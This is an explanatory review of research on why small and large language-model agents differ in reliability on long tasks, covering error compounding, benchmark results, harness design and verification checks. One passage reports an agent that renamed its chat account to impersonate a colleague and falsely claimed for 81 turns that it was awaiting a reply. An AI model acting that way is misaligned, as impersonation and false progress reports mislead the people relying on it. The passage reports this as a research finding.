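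Repairing software differs from adding up numbers because an agent has many possible actions and can sometimes undo a mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents working on software repair, command-line tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The software repair and command-line runs also had a label for every step.

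After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software repair and 5.3% in command-line work. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Self-conditioning explains only part of this increase, because hard tasks produce several mistakes whether or not one causes the next. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers planted the errors themselves, while the runs that Rahman and colleagues collected are better evidence about how much the effect matters in practice. After a first mistake, agents failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs.

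*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs by teams of agents, Wang and colleagues found that the error first appeared at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude did the annotation, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

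### What correlated errors do to the formula

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) points out that the chance of an error-free run depends only on how often the model errs while its history is still correct. One mistake may lead to more, but this doesn't make error-free runs rarer than pⁿ predicts, because those runs contain no first mistake.

In the software-repair figures, a wrong step is followed by another 40.4% of the time. If an agent errs on 3% of steps while its history is clean, its chance of 30 correct steps is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Its overall share of wrong steps settles at 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.596), or about 4.8%. Assuming independent errors at that average rate would give a chance of only 0.952³⁰, or about 23%. For a given average error rate, bunched errors therefore make error-free runs more common and give the other runs more errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a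 survey of long-running agents, also describes independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, and concludes that runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong.

What does make long tasks harder than the formula predicts is a reliability that falls while the history is still clean. Guo and colleagues tested models on puzzles in which they had to track the exact state of a rearranged list without tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed thirty. With constant reliability, the second figure would have been 0.78³, or 47%. Guo and colleagues therefore let the error rate rise with each step d:

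ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L is the amount each further step adds to it. The sum of these rates grows with the square of the number of steps, so success falls faster than pⁿ. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 moves. In these results, the number of moves a model could make before reaching that point grew with the square root of the network's internal width. Parameters grow at least with the square of width, so doubling the number of moves would take at least sixteen times as many parameters. That is a much smaller benefit from size than Sinha and colleagues reported, and the two tasks are similar enough that the difference is hard to explain.

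Errors that occur close together harm agents that could otherwise have recovered. If a model gets a fraction p of its steps right, and a fraction r of its mistakes is repaired before they spoil the task, its effective reliability per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). A model that gets 95% of its steps right and has 80% of its mistakes repaired has the same horizon, 69 steps, as one that gets 99% right with no repairs. Without repairs, the 95% model's horizon would be 14 steps, so software checks can substitute for a more reliable model. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents went on to solve the task after a first mistake 72% of the time in software repair but only 19% of the time in command-line work. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test shows the agent that something is wrong even when its own reasoning has missed it.

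### Agents that choose their own actions

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models through 10,664 runs of four artificial tasks of varying length. In three of them the model follows a stream of instructions: it keeps several account balances, tracks one variable among distractions, or applies a series of edits to a piece of text. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain. It inspects a node with a tool, finds out where the next one is, and continues until it reaches the target, so it cannot plan the route in advance. These are the success rates on that task:

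| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed) | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (size undisclosed) | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
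| Claude 3 Haiku (size undisclosed) | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

The three largest open models and the 7B and 8B models do equally well at two steps. The large models lead by an average of 58 percentage points at four steps and 64 at eight, but trail by ten at sixteen. The gap grows and then shrinks, as the formula predicts, because almost every attempt fails at sixteen steps. The order of the models there means little. Every score is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts for each model at each length, so the 7B model's 33% against the 72B model's 13% at sixteen steps would be five successes against two.

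The large models' performance also fell more suddenly than pⁿ predicts. If its per-step reliability had stayed constant, Qwen2.5 72B would have dropped from 87% at eight steps to 76% at sixteen, but it dropped to 13%. Mittal found that pⁿ was the best-fitting curve in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance was near-perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. Within long runs, per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

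Among the six open models, the correlation between per-step reliability and the logarithm of the parameter count was only 0.36, so size explains about 13% of the variation. This weak correlation doesn't contradict the steady gains within Qwen3 and Gemma 3, because the six models come from different developers and generations, and the last section showed that parameter count predicts little across families.

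Mittal also tested whether a shorter context would help by keeping only recent turns and a summary of the current state in some runs of the three instruction-following tasks. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite on their adding task, where keeping only the most recent turns let models last longer. But in that task the model needs only the latest total from the past. Shortening the history removes both old mistakes and information, and which matters more depends on the task. Mittal's result therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. Mittal's predicted success rates for well-known benchmarks are best ignored, because they don't follow from the average reliability of 0.61 they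 are supposedly based on. At that reliability, an eight-step task would succeed about 2% of the time, but Mittal predicts 42%.

More realistic tasks produce a similar pattern with less drama. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need. Success rates for seven of the models, with a standard harness, were as follows:

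| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 671B | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
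| Kimi K2.5 1,000B | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.8% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek V3 led Qwen3 32B by 12 points on the shortest tasks, 33 and 40 on the middle groups, and 28 on the longest. But scores did not consistently follow model size. Mistral's 24B model beat Llama's 70B by 25 points on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. The time a task takes a person is also a loose measure of its length for an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25.

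Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than pⁿ and attribute this to correlated errors. They assume that the third group of tasks is about four times as long as the first. On that assumption, the formula predicts that Qwen3 30B (not in the table) would fall from 75.8% to 33%, and it scored 22.2%. But other models declined more slowly than the formula predicts. DeepSeek V3 scored 84.8% against a predicted 74%, and Mistral's 24B model scored 62.6% against a predicted 30%. Correlated errors are also a poor explanation for a faster decline, for the reason given above. Harder individual steps in the longer tasks would easily explain it.

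### When long tasks go better than the formula predicts

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents' errors on the steps of a task are not independent. The benchmark, from the software company Postman, tests whether agents can complete chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading with it. The agents also attempted each subtask on its own, so the researchers could multiply the separate success rates to predict how often agents would complete a whole chain if errors were independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single subtasks, which predicts about 35% for a chain of twenty, but it completed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the chains that at least one model could complete, the predicted success rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

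Part of the difference comes from the grading, which does not check every intermediate subtask in a chain. Another part comes from the way an agent's successes cluster. For example, a model might handle every step in nine out of ten systems and none in the tenth. Its average success rate per step would be 90%, so the formula predicts 12% for a 20-step task, but the model would complete 90% of such tasks.

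This kind of clustering weakens the advantage of size on long tasks. Wan and colleagues found that the best model's odds of success were about eight times the worst model's on single subtasks, but only three to four times on chains of twenty. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 90.2% on single subtasks and 52.7% on the full chains, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 88.2% and 56.4%. The larger model did not score higher on the chains, though the difference is well within the uncertainty of about 25 points either way.

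Size seems to matter more when a company needs the same job done correctly every time. Given five attempts at each task, all 19 models solved between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, but the share they solved on all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. For the strongest models, this share was only two to four points below their average for a single attempt. For GPT-5.4 mini, which had the lowest share, it was 26 points below its average of 68.5%, though still well above the 15% expected if its attempts had been independent.

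## Which kinds of task show the gap most clearly?

The gap is widest on tasks that the larger model can usually finish and the smaller one usually can't, so the answer depends on which models are compared. Models below about 2B parameters already fall behind larger ones at calling a single tool correctly. Among the model sizes sold commercially, the gaps are widest in command-line work, work across several applications and operating a computer through its screen. Some of the narrowest gaps are on standard software-repair benchmarks.

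### Six tiers of difficulty

Realistic tasks mix many demands, so it is hard to tell which one made a small model fail. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) separates these demands with 30 small tasks in six tiers, each adding one new demand. The study tested 16 open models from 0.27B to 32B and OpenAI's GPT-5, whose size is undisclosed, in 16,542 runs. Every agent had the same eight artificial tools, for searching records, reading a record or one field of it, listing options, checking a constraint, comparing records, calculating a value and submitting a decision. The records exist only in the benchmark's own database, so they stay the same between runs and models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

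A run passes only if the agent gives the right final answer, uses the required sequence of tools, and does nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool or repeating an identical call. The table compares GPT-5 with the best open model overall, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The incident summary and the purchasing bundle are real benchmark tasks, and the other four examples are invented.

| Tier | Example | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | GPT-5 | Gemma's lead in points (95% range) |
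|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions, no tools | Summarise an incident, covering every required point | 1 | 100% | 80.0% | +20.0 (9 to 33) |
| Call one tool | Look up the price of a laptop | 2 | 100% | 97.8% | +2.2 (0 to 7) |
| Chain two tools | Search for a supplier, then use its record number to look up its delivery time | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% | −8.9 (−24 to 7) |
| Branch on a result | Check an order against a spending limit, then submit it or find a cheaper option | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% | +2.2 (−13 to 18) |
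| Combine conflicting sources | Two records give different prices for a laptop; find out which is right | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% | −2.2 (−20 to 16) |
| Plan under lasting constraints | Put together a bundle of purchases, checking each against the same limits | 10 | 0% | 10.2% | −10.2 (−18 to −2) |
| All tiers | | | 60.0% | 59.6% | +0.4 (−5 to 6) |

These figures come from matched runs of the two models. Over a larger set of 125 runs, Gemma scored 96% on single tool calls.

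The overall tie depends partly on one task. All nine of GPT-5's failures without tools were on the incident summary, where it used technical synonyms that the keyword checker did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee argue that the checker is not at fault, because smaller models passed. Their success shows the task is possible, but keeping the source's wording does not obviously make a summary better. Across the five tiers that use tools, GPT-5 leads by an average of about three points.

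The results for chaining, branching and synthesis don't show which model is better. Karmakar and Chatterjee decided in advance to call two models equivalent only if the 90% range for the difference lay within ten points either way. The overall result and the single-call tier meet that standard. The ranges for the three middle tiers are far too wide, and the synthesis data are compatible with anything from GPT-5 leading by 20 points to trailing by 16.

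Each of those ranges rests on 45 pairs of runs, from five tasks in three wordings with three repeats, so each task accounts for 20 points. The repeats add little information because the researchers set the models' randomness to zero. In the middle tiers, Gemma passed 33, 24 and 18 of its 45 runs, all multiples of three, as we would expect if the three repeats always gave the same result. Gemma effectively has about 15 results per tier, so the true ranges are probably wider than the published ones.

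GPT-5 is also no longer a frontier model. It came out in 2025 and Gemma 4 in 2026, so the small model benefited from newer training methods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the company's score on BrowseComp, the web research benchmark, rose from 65.8% with GPT-5.2 to 82.7% with GPT-5.4, and both models are newer than GPT-5. A current large model might lead in tiers where GPT-5 only tied.

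Planning under constraints is the only tier where GPT-5 clearly beat Gemma, but GPT-5 passed only five of 49 runs (10%). Another open model, Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, scored 16%. GPT-5 and Gemma failed in different ways. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and invented a tool in 36%. GPT-5 never invented a tool, but it gave up after at least two successful calls in 39% of its runs and stopped after one call or none in another 24%.

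Other benchmarks also show agents doing well on single calls and badly when they must meet several constraints at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one, GPT-4 produced a valid multi-day travel plan only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. The review also cites evidence that larger models don't automatically get better at combining skills they already have separately.

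### Where size matters within one family

AgentFloor includes five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which gives a cleaner view of size than the comparison with GPT-5:

| Qwen3 size | No tools | One call | Chain | Branch | Synthesis | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 39% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| 1.7B | 76% | 69% | 40% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| 8B | 80% | 76% | 64% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 14B | 88% | 92% | 84% | 16% | 4% | 4% |
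| 32B | 76% | 96% | 72% | 36% | 9% | 0% |

Size made the most difference on the simpler tool tasks. From the 0.6B model to the 32B model, success rose by 52 points on single tool calls and 33 points on chains of calls. Size made no consistent difference on tasks without tools, where even the 0.6B model did well, or on synthesis and planning, where models of every size almost always failed.

The results are more erratic across families. Ministral 3 14B did worse on every tier than the 8B model in the same series, scoring 24% on single calls against the smaller model's 84%. Mistral Small 3.2 24B scored 93% on single calls but only 16% on chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that the test software mishandled its tool-call format. The benchmark counts a call only if it appears in the field reserved for tool calls, so a model that writes a correct call as ordinary text gets no credit. A similar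 fault might explain the 14B model's scores, but Karmakar and Chatterjee offer no explanation for them.

The best open model on synthesis was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, at 36% against Gemma's 32%. This is weak evidence that a 4B model is better at synthesis, because a single wording of one task accounts for four points when all five repeats agree.

### Real work, by domain

AgentFloor excludes live websites, files and real software. For tasks that involve them, the most useful comparisons use models of one generation from one developer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* gives scores for three price tiers, all at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes, but Nikolić's lower bounds on size rise with price.

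| Kind of work | Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | Full model's lead over nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 54.4% | 52.4% | 5.3 points |
| Customer service | Tau2, telecoms | 98.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 6.4 |
| Using many tools | MCP Atlas | 67.2% | 57.7% | 56.1% | 11.1 |
| Work across applications | Toolathlon | 54.6% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 19.1 |
| Command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 60.0% | 46.3% | 28.8 |
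| Operating a computer | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% | 72.1% | 39.0% | 36.0 |

DeepSeek publishes its parameter counts. V4-Pro has about 1,650B parameters, 49B of them active, and V4-Flash has 284B, 13B of them active. The scores below are for the preview versions of both models. The first three rows come from Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 Pro vs Flash*, a secondary source whose Pro figures match DeepSeek's model card. The other rows come from NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026).

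| Kind of work | Benchmark | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 79.0% | 1.6 points |
| Web research | BrowseComp | 83.4% | about 73% | about 10 |
| Command-line tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.9% | 56.9% | 11.0 |
| Work across applications | Toolathlon-Verified | 55.9% | 49.7% | 6.2 |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym | 52.7% | 38.7% | 14.0 |

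Software repair shows the smallest gap in both tables, while command-line work shows a large one. One likely reason is that failing tests give agents feedback, which Rahman and colleagues credit for agents' better recovery in software repair.

Faulty benchmark tests may also hide some of the gap in software repair, because they reject correct work from large and small models alike and so lower the highest score either can reach. Karmakar and Chatterjee cite an OpenAI reanalysis that found flawed tests in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited. The team behind Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks, found that SWE-Bench Pro sometimes rejected correct solutions over details the instructions never mentioned.

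The gap between models is wider on harder software tasks. On DeepSeek's internal tests of the final versions, Pro led Flash by 2.4 points on general web-application development and by 7.6 on difficult coding problems. Much smaller models also differ more in programming than in tool calling. In *Klear-AgentForge*, the untrained Qwen3 8B and 32B scored 59.8% and 62.8% on BFCL v3, a benchmark of tool calls, but 16.4% and 41.3% on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages.

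Web research depends partly on what a model already knows. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, Pro scored 57.9% and Flash 34.1%. An agent with a search tool can look up missing facts, which may be why the gap is smaller on BrowseComp, but it still needs enough knowledge to decide what to search for. Tools narrowed the gap only slightly on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.4 led nano by 15.5 points without them and 14.4 with them.

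DeepSeek reports a similar limit for V4.1-Flash, which has 552B main parameters and uses 16B for each token it generates. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model performs about as well as leading closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails "giant models" on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose science tasks require expert knowledge.

On computer use, mini nearly matched the full model, but nano scored 33 points below mini. Nano also scored below the older GPT-5 mini on this benchmark and on two tests of image understanding. Difficulty reading screenshots is therefore a plausible cause of nano's low score, though OpenAI didn't test this.

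Smaller models' difficulty with long inputs may contribute to the gaps on command-line and multi-application work. When models had to retrieve the right one of eight similar passages from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens of text, GPT-5.4 scored 86.0%, mini 47.7% and nano 44.2%. An agent's history can grow to this length during a long task. The gap on this test is wider than any in the agent results.

These gaps can also change quickly as developers continue training. Between the preview and final versions, Pro's lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 10.3 points to 5.2. Most of that drop is a ceiling effect, because both models had moved closer to 100%. Pro's odds of success fell only from about 1.6 times Flash's to 1.5 times. For someone choosing a model for a fixed job, though, the improvement in both models matters more than the ratio between them, and the final Flash beat the preview Pro on all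 ten benchmarks that NVIDIA lists.

### Customer service: a small gap or a very large one

On the Tau2 telecoms tasks, GPT-5.4 nano scores only 6.4 points below the full GPT-5.4, but it fails about seven times as often (7.5% of the time, compared with 1.1%). That difference matters to a company handling thousands of calls.

A newer benchmark shows much larger gaps. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes 507 tasks in which an agent must question a simulated customer and then update records, for example by adding a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. Microsoft checks the final records instead of requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, since an agent can often reach the right result in other ways. AgentFloor requires a fixed sequence, so it may have marked some valid solutions as failures.

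Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task. Five of them show how little a single average reveals:

| Model | Size | Retail | Car insurance | Travel | Online bank | Consulting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 76.3% | 62.7% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 54.6% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600B | 68.2% | 29.7% | 43.1% | 44.9% | 31.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 43.1% | 29.0% | 46.4% | 27.8% | 18.4% | 32.9% |
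| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 19.2% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 675B | 11.3% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

The 27B model trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 25 points in retail, ties with it in car insurance and slightly beats it in travel. It leads the 9B model by about 27 points on average, but it is also from a later generation. Mistral-Large-3, with 675B parameters, scores below both Qwen models. It is therefore hard to predict whether a small model will be good enough just from knowing that the task is customer service. The company's specific policies and tools seem to matter more.

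### How failures change as models get stronger

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, looked at the reasons for failure. They work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, and gave 12 models 150 support tasks at CoreCraft, an imaginary online shop for computer parts. GPT-5.2 did best with 61%, against 57% for GPT-5, 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4% for Amazon's Nova 1 Pro. They sorted the failures into five levels:

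| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Tool use | Asked for gold- and platinum-tier customers with urgent tickets, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer number. |
| Planning | To list buyers of a recalled motherboard, Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium put the product's name in the field for its ID number, without looking up the number first. |
| Adaptability | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spells as one word, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. |
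| Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025. |
| Common sense | GPT-5 read that a customer wanted a refund for a package that had arrived, but did not classify the request as a return. |

Weaker models failed mostly at tool use and planning, while the strongest failed mostly at groundedness and common sense. Adaptability separated mid-ranked models from the top ones. For example, when a search for Vortex Labs returned nothing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried searching by product name instead.

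Ritchie and colleagues don't report how many failures fell into each level, so the hierarchy is their informed interpretation of the runs rather than a measurement. Part of the pattern would appear in any case, because a model that can't call the tools never reaches the point where common sense would matter. Most of the models' sizes are undisclosed, so the levels reflect differences in capability rather than size.

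Microsoft attributes 77.5% of failed runs, averaged over its 12 models, to tool use, which seems to suggest the opposite. But its category includes any failed lookup that the agent doesn't recover from, which Ritchie and colleagues would often call a failure of adaptability.

Harbor-Index gives some support for the lower end of the hierarchy. When a harness required every action in a strict text format, six open models produced an invalid action in 7.3% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. The open models also ran out of time on 31% to 46% of tasks, against about 11% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, but that is weaker evidence because Opus timed out on 32% and the open models took no more steps than GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Their steps took longer, and the Terminal-Bench team had based most of the time limits on the fastest commercial model's running time.

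Software can detect malformed calls and wrong field names and send these errors back to the model for correction. But nothing in the shop's database would show that GPT-5 had misunderstood the customer with the unwanted package.

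## How can instructions and software stand in for a larger model?

Some of what makes a task difficult is the same in every run, and some of it changes. In the equipment task, each department has its own requests and budget, but the order of the steps, the right tool for each one and the rule about the reserve stay the same. A large model can usually work out the fixed part in each run, while a small model often gets it wrong. The small model doesn't have to work it out if someone does so once and writes the answer into the prompt or the harness.

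Yang and colleagues built their method on this idea. The paper on GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts automatically, likewise describes the program's search as reasoning done in advance for future instances of a task.

Suppose a task requires ten decisions, and any mistake causes it to fail. A small model that gets each decision right 95% of the time completes 60% of tasks, and a large model that gets each right 99% of the time completes 90%. If six of the decisions are the same in every instance and the harness makes them correctly, only four remain for the model, and the success rates rise to 81% and 96%. The gap halves from 30 points to 15. The remaining gap comes from the four decisions that depend on the case and so can't be made in advance.

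Weak reasoning seems to be only part of why small models fail. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B scored 74.0% on competition mathematics problems but only 43.1% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with fixed rules. The two scores aren't on a common scale, so this is only a hint, but many of the failures examined in the paper had little to do with reasoning. For example, a model might write a sensible action as ordinary text instead of a tool call, so nothing happened.

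### Five kinds of failure and their remedies

Yang and colleagues sort agents' mistakes into five kinds, according to which ability failed. The table applies these kinds to the equipment task and separates fixes that only change text from those that need software.

| Failure | Example in the equipment task | Remedy in text | Remedy in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Picks the wrong tool or fills in a field wrongly | Fuller tool descriptions, with examples | Hide unneeded tools, simplify input formats, or combine a common sequence of calls into one tool |
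| Instruction following | Breaks the reduction policy | Repeat the key rules | Code that blocks an action that breaks a rule |
| Missing knowledge | Wrongly assumes how the reserve works | State the fact in the prompt | Build the fact into a tool |
| Long context | Forgets a budget limit it read early in the run | Load instructions only when the agent needs them | Shorten tool results, summarise the history, or store information in files |
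| Planning | Starts with a plan that can't work | Give the steps in order | A tool that carries out several steps in a fixed order |

Fixing one kind of failure can cause another. Longer instructions supply knowledge, but they also take up context and give the model more rules to follow. New tools simplify individual steps but make choosing between tools harder. Loading instructions on demand keeps the prompt short, but the model then has to identify when it needs them.

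A good harness therefore often combines several remedies. For a task that included finding anomalies in sensor data, the best harness for Gemma 4 26B-A4B replaced a database tool whose long results had filled the context. It also cut the number of tools from more than 40 to seven, and its prompt explained the naming convention for the database's tables.

Of the harnesses that Yang and colleagues optimised, 81% addressed failures to follow instructions, 81% addressed missing knowledge, 62% addressed problems with tool use and 33% addressed problems with long context. The most common remedy was adding text, which 86% of the harnesses did, while 43% created new tools and 29% filtered or adjusted existing ones. Much harness adaptation is therefore better prompting, though often combined with software. None of the successful harnesses divided the work among several agents.

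Xu and colleagues give better evidence about how much the software adds. Their harness has four layers. One rewrites the tool descriptions to include the environment's rules, and another adds relevant written procedures to the prompt. A third checks each action before the software carries it out, and the last detects loops and stalled progress. On AgentBench, which covers household chores, online shopping, command-line work and database queries, the harness raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate from 27.9% to 59.5%. Optimising only the prompt also helped, but the model scored lower that way than with the full harness in all seven environments where Xu and colleagues compared the two.

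They also removed one layer at a time. Without the action check, the success rate on airline customer service fell from 60% to about 23%, a relative drop of 61.7%. Without loop detection, the success rate on ALFWorld fell from 88.1% to about 12%. Both rates are lower than the model's rates with no harness (35.0% and 16.5%). The layers evidently depend on one another, so these drops overstate what each layer would contribute on its own.

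### The budget-approval harness, line by line

Yang and colleagues call the equipment task "budget approval". The original harness gave Gemma 4 26B-A4B a short prompt and a broad set of tools, and left the planning to the model, which completed 75.0% of the tasks. The new harness differed in three ways.

With a fixed plan, the system prompt now lists the steps in order, much like the turns in the sales department's example. The model still has to do the sums and apply the policy, but it no longer has to find out that there is a policy to open.

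**Fewer tools.** The harness hides the tools that the task doesn't need, so the model can't call them by mistake.

**A check on repeated messages.** Gemma sometimes sent the same message to the same person again and again, so the new harness includes the hook described earlier. In outline, it does this:

```
if the tool is "send message":
    if the stored message for this recipient is identical:
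        refuse the call
        return an error: already sent, go to the next step or finish
```

The outer condition limits the check to messages, so the agent can still read the same file twice. The inner condition compares the new message with the one recorded for that recipient. If they match, the error goes into the model's history instead of a confirmation. The instruction in the error matters because models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier output. The check catches only exact copies, so a reworded duplicate would get through.

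With these changes the small model completed 98.3% of the tasks at about 8% of the cost per task of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 97.3% with the original harness. The two are effectively tied, since each model attempted the 60 tasks three times and the one-point difference amounts to about two attempts in 180. The method closed the gap in only seven of 21 combinations of task and small model, so this was one of its better results.

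Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the new harness, reading records of Gemma's failed runs and proposing changes over 23 rounds. Yang and colleagues could afford more rounds with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, but the resulting harnesses were worse. Gemma's success therefore still depended on a large model, which worked out the recurring part of the task once instead of in every run.

A shorter list of tools can help a model even when the longer list also contains the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites several studies in which models called tools less accurately as the list grew or as more of the tools resembled one another. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, give the example of a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. A calendar may offer tools to search for, read, update, create and delete events, all of which sound relevant. Only the search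 tool is useful at first, because the update tool needs the event's ID, which the agent doesn't have yet, and creating a new event would leave the old one in place.

Babu and Iyer automate this reasoning. They list what information each tool needs and produces, and their software finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal. It shows the model only the next tool in that sequence, first the search tool and then the update tool, and the model fills in the details of each call. On 102 tasks with four models, this method cut the number of visible tools from 100 to one and token use by about 90%. The models succeeded about as often as with the best other filter tested.

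However, the tasks were artificial, with prepared tool results and a known correct sequence. A filter that shows one tool at a time effectively does the planning, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks where nobody can list each tool's inputs and outputs in advance.

### When does checking an agent's work help?

The repeated-message check is very reliable because two messages are either identical or not. Most checks are less certain. They miss some errors and object to some correct work, and a model that tries to fix correct work may break it. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the overall effect on one step:

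p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- p is the probability that the model gets the step right without a check.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong steps that the check flags.
- r is the fix rate, the share of flagged errors that the model then repairs.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct steps that the check flags.
- b is the breakage rate, the share of false alarms after which the model spoils a correct step.
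- p′ is the probability that the step is right after the check.

The formula adds up the two ways in which a step can end up right. Either it was right to begin with and the check did not lead the model to break it, or it was wrong and the check led to a repair. Subtracting p from both sides shows that checking helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

so that the check repairs more steps than it ruins.

If a model gets 95% of steps right, a check might catch 80% of its errors and lead to a repair in 70% of those cases. Suppose the check also flags 5% of correct steps, and the model breaks 30% of those. The share of steps that end up correct is then p′ = 0.95 × (1 − 0.015) + 0.05 × 0.56, or about 0.964. The chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 60% to 69%.

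The same check would harm a better model. With these rates it helps only when p is below 0.56 / 0.575, or about 97.4%. A model that gets 99% of steps right has few errors to catch and many correct steps to spoil:

| Chance of completing ten steps | Small model, p = 0.95 | Large model, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60% | 90% |
| Check with false alarms | 69% | 82% |
| Same check without false alarms | 80% | 96% |

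Using the check with false alarms on both models would shrink the large model's lead from 30 points to 13, but partly by making the large model worse. It would be better to leave the check off for the large model, which would then lead by 21 points. A check without false alarms can't do harm, and the formula then reduces to the simpler one given for repaired mistakes in the discussion of long tasks.

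Dastidar measured these rates in a product made by his company, Leni, on 400 spreadsheet tasks, treating each task as a single step. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a spreadsheet, and ordinary spreadsheet software recalculates every formula. A 4B model trained for this job then compares the results with the request and flags mismatches. It checked 397 spreadsheets, 40 of which contained errors. It flagged eight of the 40 (c = 0.20) and none of the correct ones (f = 0), and the system repaired six of the eight (r = 0.75).

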